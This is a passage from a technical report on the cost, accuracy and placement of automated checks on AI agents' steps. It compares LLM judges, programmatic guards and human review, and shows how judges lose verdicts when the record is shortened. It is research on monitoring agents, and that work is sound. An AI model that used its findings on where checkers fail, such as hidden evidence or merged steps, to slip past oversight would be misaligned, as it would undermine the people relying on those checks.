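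Programmatic checks use no model tokens, so they make it possible to measure caused costs separately. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares two kinds of check on the airline customer-service tasks of tau2-bench. PolicyGuard is a language model that reads the conversation and the airline's policy before the agent changes any data, such as a booking. If it rejects the change, it tells the agent what is missing. ToolGuard does a similar job with Python functions that check the details of the proposed change but don't have access to the conversation.

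The table shows the total bill for 200 runs (50 tasks, four times each). PolicyGuard used the same model as the agent.

| Agent | No checks | PolicyGuard | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | $10.83 | $13.08 (+21%) | $11.67 (+8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $50.26 (+7%) | $58.76 (+25%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $19.86 (+7%) | $21.45 (+16%) |

PolicyGuard, which checks actions with a language model, added $0.56, $0.80 and $0.35 per trial of 50 tasks for the three agents. ToolGuard, which uses Python functions, raised the bill more than PolicyGuard did for two of the three agents, even though the bill excludes the cost of running those functions. ToolGuard rejected 71% to 79% of attempted changes and gave fixed error messages, so the agents often tried again without knowing what to fix. On tasks that required a change, it added 3.9 to 5.8 conversation turns per run, compared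 with 1.7 to 3.8 for PolicyGuard.

ToolGuard also has a direct cost that the model bill doesn't include, because its functions look up customer and booking records themselves. Kang and colleagues estimate seven to nine such look-ups per run on the tasks that required a change, based on the program code rather than a count of actual calls. The look-ups are cheap in a simulated airline but might not be for a company that pays for each database query.

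### Overheads measured on whole runs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report larger overheads in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Without checks, one model call chose each action, while with checks, a planner, an actor and a verifier made separate calls to the same model. If the verifier rejected an action, the actor could try up to three times, after which the system carried out its last proposal anyway.

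This design used 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens and 1.6 to 2.2 times the model calls of the version without checks. Tokens rose more than calls because the planner's and verifier's messages made later prompts longer. These ratios can't be used as c because they also include the planner, the retries and the longer prompts. If the planner and verifier shared the increase equally, the verifier would add 0.5 to 0.9 times the original token use, including retries. This is only a rough guide, because the paper does not separate the two. Sah and colleagues reconstructed the token counts from saved messages and left out the tool descriptions that the server adds to each prompt, so the absolute figures are too low.

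Some runs also use far more tokens than the average. For GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with a planner and a verifier, the median run used 81,000 tokens and the average was 130,000, but one run in twenty used 355,000 or more. Without the planner and verifier, one run in twenty used 129,000 or more. A budget based on the average would run out in many of the long runs, which are often the ones where the agent is already having trouble.

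The extra tokens produced few additional successes. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 22.7% of airline runs without checks and 23.3% with a policy-aware verifier, so tokens per successful run rose about 2.7 times. Only 6% to 26% of runs with a policy rejection succeeded, depending on the model and the tasks. Over 95% of rejections were isolated, and only 28 episodes reached the limit of three in a row. All three rejections in each of those episodes had the same reason, and only one of the 28 episodes succeeded. A higher retry limit would have used more tokens for almost no gain.

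Both models are small and rarely succeed, so a stronger agent might make better use of a rejection. But the contrast with PolicyGuard's 7% to 21% overhead comes from the number of checks, which is needed to interpret any overhead percentage. PolicyGuard checks only the calls that change data, about 1.3 to 1.6 per task, while Sah and colleagues' verifier checks every action.

### Waiting time

The overhead of the same checks looks much larger when measured in seconds. Kang and colleagues recorded how long the agent waited for each approved change, including the time to carry out the change.

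| Agent | Median delay per approved change | Average task, no checks | Average task, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 7.9 s | 32.4 s | 45.3 s (+40%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 s | 38.7 s | 57.7 s (+49%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.2 s | 67.5 s | 112.3 s (+66%) |

The figures for GPT 5.4 give a rough estimate of c in both time and money. An unchecked run has 25 messages on average, and about half come from the agent, so each agent message takes about 2.6 seconds, including the simulated customer's replies. A check takes 7.9 seconds, or about three steps, so c is about 3 in time. In money, the extra $2.25 covers about 250 checks, or 0.9 cents each, while an agent message costs about 0.4 cents, so c is about 2. The $2.25 includes the extra turns that rejections caused, so the direct cost of a check is probably lower.

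A service with customers waiting should measure c in time, and an overnight batch job should measure it in money. The two measures can lead to different spacings for the same check. Kang and colleagues timed calls without caching, so caching might shorten the delays.

Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini to check the GPT 5.4 agent cut the median delay from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds and the cost by about 13%. If that 13% applies to the whole bill, checking adds about 5% to the cost of an unchecked agent, down from 21%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials also fell, from 58% to 52%, but was still above the 46% without checks.

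Tasks took 32.8 seconds on average with the smaller checker, only 0.4 seconds longer than with no checks. At 1.08 checks per task and 2.6 seconds per check, the expected increase is about 3 seconds. Differences in server load or in the simulated customers' replies probably account for the difference, so whole-task times are too noisy to measure a fast check, and timing the individual calls is better.

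The agent can keep working during a check if it can undo the step being checked. It can undo a spreadsheet entry, for example, but not a payment. During an eight-second check it would take about three more steps, which would be wasted if the checker rejected the step being checked. If the checker rejects 12.5% of steps, as in the earlier example, the agent wastes about 0.4 steps per check on average, instead of waiting for the time it takes to do three.

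Running several checks at once shortens a batch job but doesn't shorten any one agent's wait. Sanayei and colleagues' checker, Sauron, took 17.1 minutes to grade ten runs one at a time and 3.6 minutes to grade them with up to eight at once.

### Programs, model calls, agentic judges and people

Sanayei and colleagues directly compared a single model call with an agentic judge, which gathers its own evidence over several turns. They planted faults in records of a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, and each checker had to decide whether one stated requirement had been met. All the checkers used GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row is an estimate that assumes a person takes two minutes and costs $60 an hour.

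| Check | Cost per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, reads only the request and the reply (Autorubric) | $0.02 | 14 s |
| Single call, also reads the full record | $0.26 | 14 s |
| Agentic judge, searches the record and the final files (Sauron) | $0.21 | 30 s |
| Agentic judge, inspects the final files but not the record (Gandalf) | $0.67 | 140 s |
| Agentic judge, inspects the files and has the full record in its prompt | $0.99 | 66 s |
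| Person (assumed) | $2.00 | 120 s, plus any wait for the person |

The two-cent check is poor value because it raised false alarms more often than it caught faults. Sauron caught more faults than the single call that read the full record, with fewer false alarms and at a lower cost. It cost less even though it read about 45,000 tokens per decision, compared with about 28,000 for the single call, because more of its input was cached. An agentic judge rereads its own conversation at every turn, and 80% of Sauron's input came from the cache, compared with 13% for the single call.

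Long prompts cost money even with caching. In a separate test, Sanayei and colleagues put the full record into Sauron's prompt instead of letting it search. The cost tripled, partly because the judge took 2.65 times as many turns, and accuracy hardly changed. Sauron also cost 63% more when it investigated each requirement separately than when it grouped related requirements so that they could share evidence.

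Grading a whole run takes much more work than checking one requirement. Sauron cost $298 to grade 100 real assistant runs with about 26 requirements each, or about $3 per run. The typical run had 20 tool calls. In the invoice example, 20 cached agent steps would cost about $1.19, so grading at this price would cost as much as two and a half runs. That makes sense for valuable work or for testing an agent before release, but is hard to justify every few steps.

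Some bills in this part of the study don't match the token counts. Archipelago, which compares the files before and after a run, cost $2,058 for 82 million input tokens and 0.65 million output tokens. At the prices that fit the other checkers, those tokens would cost at most about $850, even without caching. The token counts may leave out some calls. This mismatch makes the published ratio of Archipelago's cost to Sauron's, 6.9, less certain than the other ratios.

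A program has the lowest running cost, but a person or a model has to write it, and the cost of writing it is spread over all the runs it checks. If writing a checker costs $5 and it checks 1,000 runs, the cost is half a cent per run. If the agent does the task only once, the cost is $5 for that run. Test suites can take minutes to run, so a program that costs almost no money to run may still have a large c in time.

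The larger risk is a program that rejects good work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write a checker for each task without showing them a correct solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, their system's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A correct agent would fail such a check more often than not, and a retry wouldn't help. Tests written by people have similar faults. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, they flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

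### When every flag goes to a person

Many systems use an automatic checker first and ask a person to review whatever it rejects. The reviewer's time is then part of the cost of the automatic check. Suppose a model call costs 12 cents and rejects 12.5% of steps, and each rejection takes $2 of a reviewer's time. The reviews add an average of 25 cents per check, about twice the price of the model call. Including them would raise c at step 50 of the invoice run from 1 to about 3. The reviewer can prevent some unnecessary retries, which offsets part of the 25 cents, but the calculation should still include the cost of the reviews.

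Kim and colleagues found that whether a reference checker is practical depends largely on how often it rejects real references. They estimate that about 2% of references in papers submitted to a conference are invented, or about 20 in every 1,000. The table applies two models' measured rates to 1,000 such references, again assuming two minutes per review.

| Checker | Invented references caught | Sound references flagged | Review time |
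|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 of 20 | 688 of 980 | 23.5 hours |

The difference in the price of the model calls is negligible compared with the cost of 21 hours of a person's time. The small open-weight models did worse, flagging more than 95% of references, so a person would still have had to check almost all of them.

Giving the checker tools can increase false flags. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search reference databases up to five times per entry, it caught nearly all the invented references but flagged 3.4 times as many sound ones as it did without search. Databases are incomplete, and the model tended to treat one failed search as proof that a paper didn't exist. For 1,000 references, this would add about 300 false flags, or ten hours of review.

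As a remedy, Kim and colleagues ran a rule-based program first and sent only the references it left undecided to a language model. The program decided 86% of the references. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the combination caught 99% of invented references and flagged 3.7% of sound ones. Kim and colleagues wrote the program alongside the benchmark and warn that these results are an upper limit.

### Which figures will last

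Dollar amounts and response times will go out of date first because they depend on a particular model, its price and the load on its servers. Sanayei and colleagues ran the same 2,586 checks on three models from the GPT-5.6 family.

| Model running Sauron | Total tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 million | $298 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93 million | $64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 114 million | $7.80 |

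Luna used two thirds more tokens than Sol but cost 38 times less, with somewhat lower accuracy. A year's price cuts could change a bill by a similar factor, but they hardly affect c if the agent and the checker use the same model, because both get cheaper together. If only the checker moves to a cheaper model, c falls sharply in money but may rise in tokens.

Ratios can still go out of date when the relative prices of tokens change. In the worked example, a checker without caching costs as much as 7.1 agent steps at step 50 because cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones. If cached tokens cost half as much as new ones, c would be 2.0. Ratios can also change with a new model, which may write five times as much reasoning before its verdict.

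If a developer logs the new input tokens, cached input tokens, output tokens and seconds for each agent and checker call, they can recalculate the money-based c from old logs when prices change, without measuring again. Labeling retries separately in the log keeps the direct cost of the checks separate from the work they cause.

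## Do the estimates carry over to other tasks and models?

Measuring e, d, f and c takes work, so developers would like to reuse their estimates. An old estimate can become wrong after a change in the type of task, the agent model, the checker or its prompt, or the harness or context format. These changes affect different numbers. For example, a new harness can change all four, but a new checker doesn't affect e.

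### A new type of task

*Harness^2* (2026) ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in the same harness on three sets of tasks and measured how often its tool calls failed. The failure rate was 0.8% on WorkBuddy-Bench (coding, web and office tasks), 2.0% on LAB (legal work) and 14.4% on JobBench (professional work such as research assistance). If these were per-step error rates (e), perfect checks that cost as much as a step should come every 11, 7 and 2 steps, respectively.

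Tool-error rates aren't values of e, because a failed call usually returns an error message and the agent can try again. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), agents made at least one tool error in 32% of conversations, but a model's tool-error rate was only weakly related to how often it got the right answer. How often it recovered from tool errors was a better guide. Tool errors are easy to count and can help a developer notice that a new task type is different, but they can't replace labelled steps. Estimates from labelled data vary too. Counting one error per failed run gave error rates of 3.5% to 10.2% of steps across AgentProcessBench's four sources.

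A checker's accuracy also varies with the task. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether titles recommended by language models existed in a shop's or service's catalogue. On 201 titles that a person had also checked, the judge was wrong 2.3% of the time for films, 7.5% for local businesses and 21.8% for toys. If a title missing from the catalogue counts as a "wrong" item, d and f can be calculated from the published figures.

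| Catalogue | Judge's error rate | Missing titles rejected (d) | Real titles rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 28 of 28 | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| Amazon (toys) | 17 of 78 (21.8%) | 33 of 41 (80%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |

A developer who measured f on films and then used the judge on toys would expect one false rejection in 40 but get one in four. The toy catalogue has about 890,000 entries, many of them obscure products with long names, so its titles are harder to match. Ravikumar chose the sample partly based on earlier verdicts on the titles, so these values of d and f wouldn't hold exactly for all recommendations.

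The share of titles that the judge placed in the toy catalogue was nevertheless only 1.3 points below the person's figure, because its 8 wrong acceptances and 9 wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. For Yelp, all 6 errors were in the same direction, and the gap was 7.5 points. A judge can therefore estimate e well on a task where it would be a poor check.

Fiedler's exam questions allow the same comparison across school subjects. In this table, Mistral Large judged whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, led to the right answer.

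| Subject | Gemma 3: d | Gemma 3: f | Qwen 2.5: d | Qwen 2.5: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51% | 11% | 57% | 5% |
| Biology | 35% | 25% | 40% | 1% |
| Law | 28% | 14% | 34% | 16% |
| Engineering | 64% | 30% | 80% | 35% |

The judge caught more than twice as many errors in engineering as in law, but it also rejected about twice as much sound work. It judged single answers, not agent steps, so the values themselves don't apply to agents.

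### A new agent model

In the same table, changing only the agent changed how often Mistral Large rejected sound answers. In biology, it rejected 25% of Gemma 3's and 1% of Qwen 2.5's, on the same questions and with the same prompt.

Suppose a developer measures d and f on Qwen 2.5 and then switches to Gemma 3. The judge rejected 30.1% of Gemma 3's answers. With Qwen's d and f, the correction formula turns this into an estimated error rate of about 76%, but the true rate was 23%. In Fiedler's comparison of the two models, Gemma 3 was 5 points more accurate, but reusing Qwen's calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

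If d′ and f′ are the values measured on the old agent, and d and f are the true values for the new one, the error in the estimate is

estimated e − true e = [e(d − d′) + (1 − e)(f − f′)] / (d′ − f′)

As with sampling error, a change in f distorts the estimate far more than a change in d when errors are rare. If e is 5% and d is 0.6, an increase in f from 5% to 8% from one agent to another would roughly double the estimated error rate, to 10.2%.

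Fiedler recommends comparing the gap d − f between the two agents before reusing a calibration set. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, reuse isn't defensible. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence in favor of reuse. In engineering, the interval for Mistral Large included zero, yet the reused calibration gave Gemma 3 a lead of 21 points when the true lead was 1. The judge's d was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 and its f was 5 points lower, so the two differences partly cancelled in d − f. Comparing d and f separately is safer.

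This test needs labelled cases from the new agent, so reusing the calibration set saves less work than it seems to. A developer who has confirmed that a judge's rates stay the same across several agents has more reason to reuse those rates for the next agent.

The new agent's own e will also differ, as it did between the Qwen3 models in Serval's record-processing test, and it can change by task. When *Harness^2* used a harness tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash with other models, without changing it, coding scores rose by 17.3 points for GLM-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gained 6.4 points on office tasks. A correction such as "the new model makes half as many errors" would therefore have to be measured for each type of task.

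### A new checker or a new prompt

Replacing the checker is the easiest change to handle, because the labelled runs stay valid. The developer runs the new checker on them and counts again. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) show in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* that this recount is necessary. They gave seven judge models the same steps from 250 AgentProcessBench runs, with four kinds of prompt. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four of the models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each label so that the most common label doesn't dominate.

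| Judge | Gives a verdict directly | Lists its evidence first | May ask for more of the record | Lists evidence, then audits its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.8% | 68.6% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.4% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.2% | 21.8% | 23.5% | 23.4% |

Asking for evidence first took Gemma from the worst of the four to nearly the best, but halved Llama's score. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore not help another. Even versions in the same family can respond differently. The final audit didn't change Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance but made Gemini 2.5 Flash much worse.

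A judge that detects more errors can still be a worse check if it also rejects more sound work. On Gemma 3's mathematics answers, replacing Mistral Large with Gemma 4 31B raised d from 51% to 76% and left f at about 12%. On the engineering answers, it raised d from 64% to 89% but also raised f from 30% to 53%, so the new judge rejected more than half of the sound work.

Part of any measured difference is chance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, reran its judge three times on identical runs, and the measured success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Rerunning the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, so in this test the judge added about as much noise as the agents.

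### A new harness or context format

The largest published differences come from changing the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in SWE-agent, a harness built for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's success rate fell from 46% to 12%. If the runs were equally long and the error rate constant, both drops would mean that the per-step error rate was about 2.8 times as high and that checks should be about 1.7 times as frequent.

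*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to contradict this. It ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the task explained 32% of the variance in the results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. For a pass-or-fail score, 0.3% means that a harness typically differs from the average by less than 3 points, while a 34-point gap would be about 12% of the variance. The results most likely disagree because all three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suit coding. Averaging over models also hides exceptions such as Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

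Newer models may depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected published results in which GPT-4o solved 23% to 39% of coding tasks, depending on the harness, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73% to 78%. Different teams produced these figures, so part of the variation may come from how they ran the tests.

Changing the harness may change where an agent makes errors, even when its success rate stays the same. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks with a statistical model that separates the effects of models, harnesses and tasks. On the nine benchmarks of one leaderboard, the harness probably affected which tasks an agent solved more than the model did (84% probability under their statistical model). An e measured in the old harness may therefore still be right on average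 but wrong for every type of step. Agreement between two harnesses' rankings of the same models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Small tests can't separate the effect of the harness from noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching the harness setting moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by up to 27 points, or 4 tasks out of 15, while noise from running each task only once amounted to 2 tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a design that runs every model in every harness several times, then splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the combination of the two, and repeated runs.

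The harness also changes what counts as a step and how many tokens it uses. In *Harness^2*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's tool-error rate on the legal tasks fell from 2.0% to 1.6% after one round of automatic edits to its harness, but the model made 21% more calls, so errors per task hardly changed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. Token use measured for one pairing of model and harness is therefore a poor predictor of token use for another.

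Context formats also affect the agent. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool calls with a correct history and with the model's own history, mistakes included. By the sixth step, the models had lost about 70% of the ability they showed with a correct history. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, because after a first mistake the expected answer depended on values the model could no longer work out. Noorain and colleagues recommend scoring each call against the state the agent is actually in, which a placement model also needs after a missed error.

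### When the checker sees a shortened record

Many harnesses shorten the record before a checker reads it. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested whether correct verdicts stay correct when this happens, which they call verification transport. They took finished runs and changed only what the judge could see. In one version, several low-level steps appeared as a single action with its result. In another, the judge saw that the agent had delegated part of the work and saw the result, but not the work itself. In the third, a marker replaced an early part of the history. They then counted how many verdicts were correct on the full record but became wrong or disappeared on the shortened one.

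Across seven judges, four prompts and four benchmarks, the judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when steps were merged, 30.9% with delegation and 20.3% with a shortened history. Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

Some of the loss comes from the judge's own inconsistency. The count starts from verdicts that were correct the first time, so a judge whose verdicts vary will lose some of them on any second reading. With the merged steps restored, about 7% of these verdicts were still wrong or missing, so roughly 24 of the 31 points seem to come from evidence the judge couldn't see. Hiding even a small amount of evidence can have a large effect. In a separate test with two judges and two benchmarks, 17% to 24% of the correct verdicts were lost when a quarter of the evidence in one block of steps was hidden, and 21% to 31% were lost when three quarters was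 hidden.

The kind of loss depends on the prompt. With merged steps, judges that gave a direct verdict lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, nearly all of which became wrong. Judges that listed their evidence first lost 34.5%, with 24.0% becoming missing verdicts and 10.6% becoming wrong. A placement model therefore needs to include how the system treats a missing verdict. For example, an evidence-first judge might have d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 on the full record and lose these shares of its correct verdicts on both wrong and sound steps. Treating a missing verdict as a rejection would then raise f to about 38%, while treating it as acceptance would lower d to about 39%.

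The remedy is to measure d and f on the record in the form the live checker will receive. A harness can also keep the full record and let the checker search it, as Sauron does.

### What an average hides

METR's repeated runs of the same task usually either all passed or all failed, and other tests show this pattern too. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on 100 database tasks. The model solved 65 tasks every time and 28 never, and the other 7 had mixed results. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the average success rate had stayed the same, about 35 would have had three identical results instead of 93.

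In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of the combinations of model and task gave the same result every time, and eight of the 33 tasks, most of them sensitive to timing, accounted for more than half of the variation. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to product data, Kimi K3 solved 59% of tasks in all three attempts, 29% in one or two, and 12% in none.

The cost formula fits only tasks that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If a task always fails, checks and retries only add cost, and the system needs a person or a different method. Checks are also wasted on tasks that always succeed.

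The same applies to steps. Suppose two clients send their invoices to the 16-step agent, and the average error rate is 5% per step for both. For client A, every step fails 5% of the time. For client B, step 9 fails half the time, because the agent has to choose the right day's exchange rate, and the other 15 steps each fail 2% of the time. Checks are perfect, each check costs as much as one step, and the agent can succeed at step 9 if it tries again.

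| Checks after steps | Expected cost, client A | Expected cost, client B |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | 24.6 | 26.9 |
| 8, 9, 16 | 27.1 | 23.8 |

Client A's workflow needs evenly spaced checks. For client B, the agent should save its work just before step 9, check right after that step, and otherwise leave long stretches unchecked. Using the wrong schedule costs 10% more for A and 13% more for B, and the developer can't tell from the average e which schedule each client needs.

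### Separate estimates and partial pooling

Estimating a separate e for each type of step, such as reading a file, converting a currency or sending a message, would help but needs many more labels. With 300 labelled steps and ten types, each type has about 30 steps. If one of those 30 steps is wrong, the 95% interval for that type's e runs from 0.1% to 17%, which is compatible with almost any spacing between checks. The harness also has to recognise a step's type before the step runs, or it can't use the type to place checks.

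Partial pooling is a compromise between one average and many noisy estimates. It moves each type's rate towards the mean of the group, and moves it further when the type has few labels:

estimate for a type = (errors in that type + m × group mean) / (steps of that type + m)

Here m is the weight of the group mean, counted in steps, and it depends on how much the true rates differ between types. If the group mean is μ and the standard deviation of the true rates is s, a common choice is m = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1. With a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points, m is about 40. Zhou and colleagues left open how much weight a benchmark figure should keep when an agent's own results come in, and m gives that weight.

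| Step type | Wrong steps | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Converting a currency | 6 of 20 | 30% | 13% |
| Choosing an exchange rate | 3 of 6 | 50% | 11% |

The last row shows the main weakness of pooling. If that step fails half the time, six observations are too few to bring the pooled rate close to one half, so the pooled rate hides a step that needs a check. A developer who sees 3 errors in 6 should label more of those steps before trusting either the raw or the pooled rate. Pooling also assumes that the step types have similar error rates, so the rate for a payment that can't be undone shouldn't be estimated from file reading.

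Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence that pooling helps, but their evidence is about whole models, not steps. They used partial pooling to estimate each model's general ability from nine benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

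With the harnesses they had, even unlimited similar tasks would have improved the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the remaining uncertainty came from the harness. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Likewise, someone estimating e for several workflows should label a few runs from each instead of many from one.

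### Re-estimating after a change

Which numbers need measuring again depends on what changed.

| Change | Measure again | Can old human labels be reused? |
|---|---|---|
| New task type | e, d, f and c | No |
| New agent model | e, d, f and c | Only if d and f prove stable on a new sample |
| New checker or prompt | d, f and c | Yes, by running the new checker on the labelled runs |
| New harness or context format | e and c, and d and f if the checker's view changes | For d and f, if the old runs can be converted to the new format |

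Pinterest has a routine of this kind for a related problem, measuring how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model labels a random sample every day. The team fixes the model version where it can and tests every model update on expert-labelled cases, because recall differed by more than ten points between models. People also label a random part of each day's sample, which gives d and f for current content and can reveal drift when nobody has knowingly changed anything. If the measured rate jumps, the team reruns the model on the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change.

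An agent team could copy most of this. The main limit is again that a random sample contains few errors. At e = 1% and 100 labelled steps a week, the team would need months to notice a fall in d, but would notice a rise in f much sooner.

Small improvements are also hard to confirm. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of three models in two harnesses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that the study ran each configuration ten times on 500 coding tasks and concluded that detecting a 2-point gain in the success rate takes about 9 such runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Near a 50% success rate, a 2-point gain would lower e by only about 6%, so a developer deciding where to place checks can usually ignore it.

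### Intervals that resample whole tasks

Steps from the same run share a task description, a context and often a cause of failure, so treating them as independent makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose an agent does 50 tasks four times each, in runs of 16 steps, and 5% of the 3,200 steps are wrong. The usual formula, which assumes independent steps, gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. If all the errors fall in 10 of the tasks, where a quarter of the steps are wrong, the real margin is about 2.9 points.

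The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, handles this if it draws whole tasks. A program picks 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps every run and step of each, and recalculates e. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the program should keep both agents' runs of each task together, as Fiedler did with two models' answers to each question. If the estimate also uses a calibration set, the program has to resample that too.

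The bootstrap can't supply cases that the sample lacks. The judge in Ravikumar's study rejected all three titles that were missing from the film catalogue, so every resample containing any of them gives d = 100%, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in d. When Ravikumar applied the correction formula there, three of the four corrected error rates came out below zero. The interval also describes only tasks like those in the sample. If all 50 tasks came from client A, even a million resamples could not reveal a problem with client B's step 9.

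## How exact do the estimates need to be?

Most of the estimates so far have wide intervals, and a new agent, task or harness can make them obsolete. How much this matters depends on what a developer uses the estimates for. An error rate that is wrong by a factor of two barely affects the cost of a checking schedule, but it has a much larger effect on a forecast of how often the agent will finish correctly.

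### Acting on the wrong error rate

Suppose the true error rate e is 0.049 per step, and a perfect check costs as much as a step (c = 1). A developer who doesn't know the true rate puts an estimate into the formula for the best spacing between checks. The cost of the run then depends on that spacing and the true rate.

| Error rate the developer assumes | Steps between checks | Cost per finished step | Extra cost |
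|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 (a quarter of the true rate) | 9 | 1.75 | 14% |
| 0.025 (half) | 6 | 1.58 | 3% |
| 0.049 (correct) | 4 | 1.53 | none |
| 0.098 (double) | 3 | 1.55 | 1% |
| 0.196 (four times) | 2 | 1.66 | 9% |

With checks every nine steps, 36% of stretches contain an error and the agent has to redo them, so a large underestimate is expensive.

The cost changes so little near the best spacing because two costs pull in opposite directions. When errors are rare, the overhead per step, meaning everything beyond the cost of the step itself, is roughly

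overhead = c/k + e × k

In this sum, c/k is each step's share of the check, and e × k is the work the agent repeats. The total overhead is smallest when the two parts are equal. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, derives the same balance for supercomputers. If the assumed e is wrong by a factor of r, the spacing is wrong by a factor of √r. One part of the overhead then grows by √r, the other shrinks by √r, and the total becomes (√r + 1/√r)/2 times the minimum. The overhead is 6% above the minimum if e is wrong by a factor of two, 25% above for a factor of four and 74% above for a factor of ten.

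Real failures give similar results. In *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, El-Sayed and Schroeder replayed the logs of 23,600 failures from 20 supercomputer systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory to calculate how much computing time Young's rule would have wasted with a wrong failure rate. On the two systems they show, when the rate was off by a factor of two in either direction, the wasted time stayed within 5–10% of its value with the correct rate. In the table above, using half or double the true rate raises the overhead by 9% and 4%, respectively.

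El-Sayed and Schroeder also found that developers don't need to know the failure rate in advance. They started from recent failures, then updated the average and recalculated the interval after each new one. With an averaging window of at least 30 days, this worked about as well as knowing the long-run rate from the start. But a wrong agent step may go unnoticed, whereas a supercomputer failure is obvious when it happens. The logs therefore support coarse estimates of e and c, but they can't be used to estimate the detection probability d or the false-rejection rate f.

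An error in c has a similar effect to an error in e, because the best spacing depends mainly on the ratio between c and e. For example, a developer might assume c = 1 when the checker misses the cache discount and a check actually costs 7.1 steps, as in the earlier 50-step example. At e = 0.049, checking every four steps would then cost 21% more than checking every nine.

The estimates can be even rougher when errors are rare, because the overhead is a small part of the total. At e = 0.001, using an estimate of a quarter or four times the true rate adds less than 2% to the total. The shape of the hazard also matters less than the dispute over METR's data might suggest. In the earlier Weibull example, where the best spacing grew from about 17 steps to 36, checking every 26 steps throughout would add only about 1% relative to the best spacing after ten minutes and 0.2% after six hours.

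Two developers with different estimates of e could end up with quite different schedules but similar bills. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best checkpoints for a 16-step image-editing task at per-step success rates from 60% to 99%. At rates up to 70%, their model places a check after nearly every step, and the number of checks falls sharply as the rate rises.

### Forecasting success

The cost table is for perfect checks, which leave no errors in the finished work. When checks are imperfect, an estimate good enough for choosing how far apart to space them may still predict success poorly. The next table uses the 16-step invoice run, with e = 0.05, a check after every step and c = 1.

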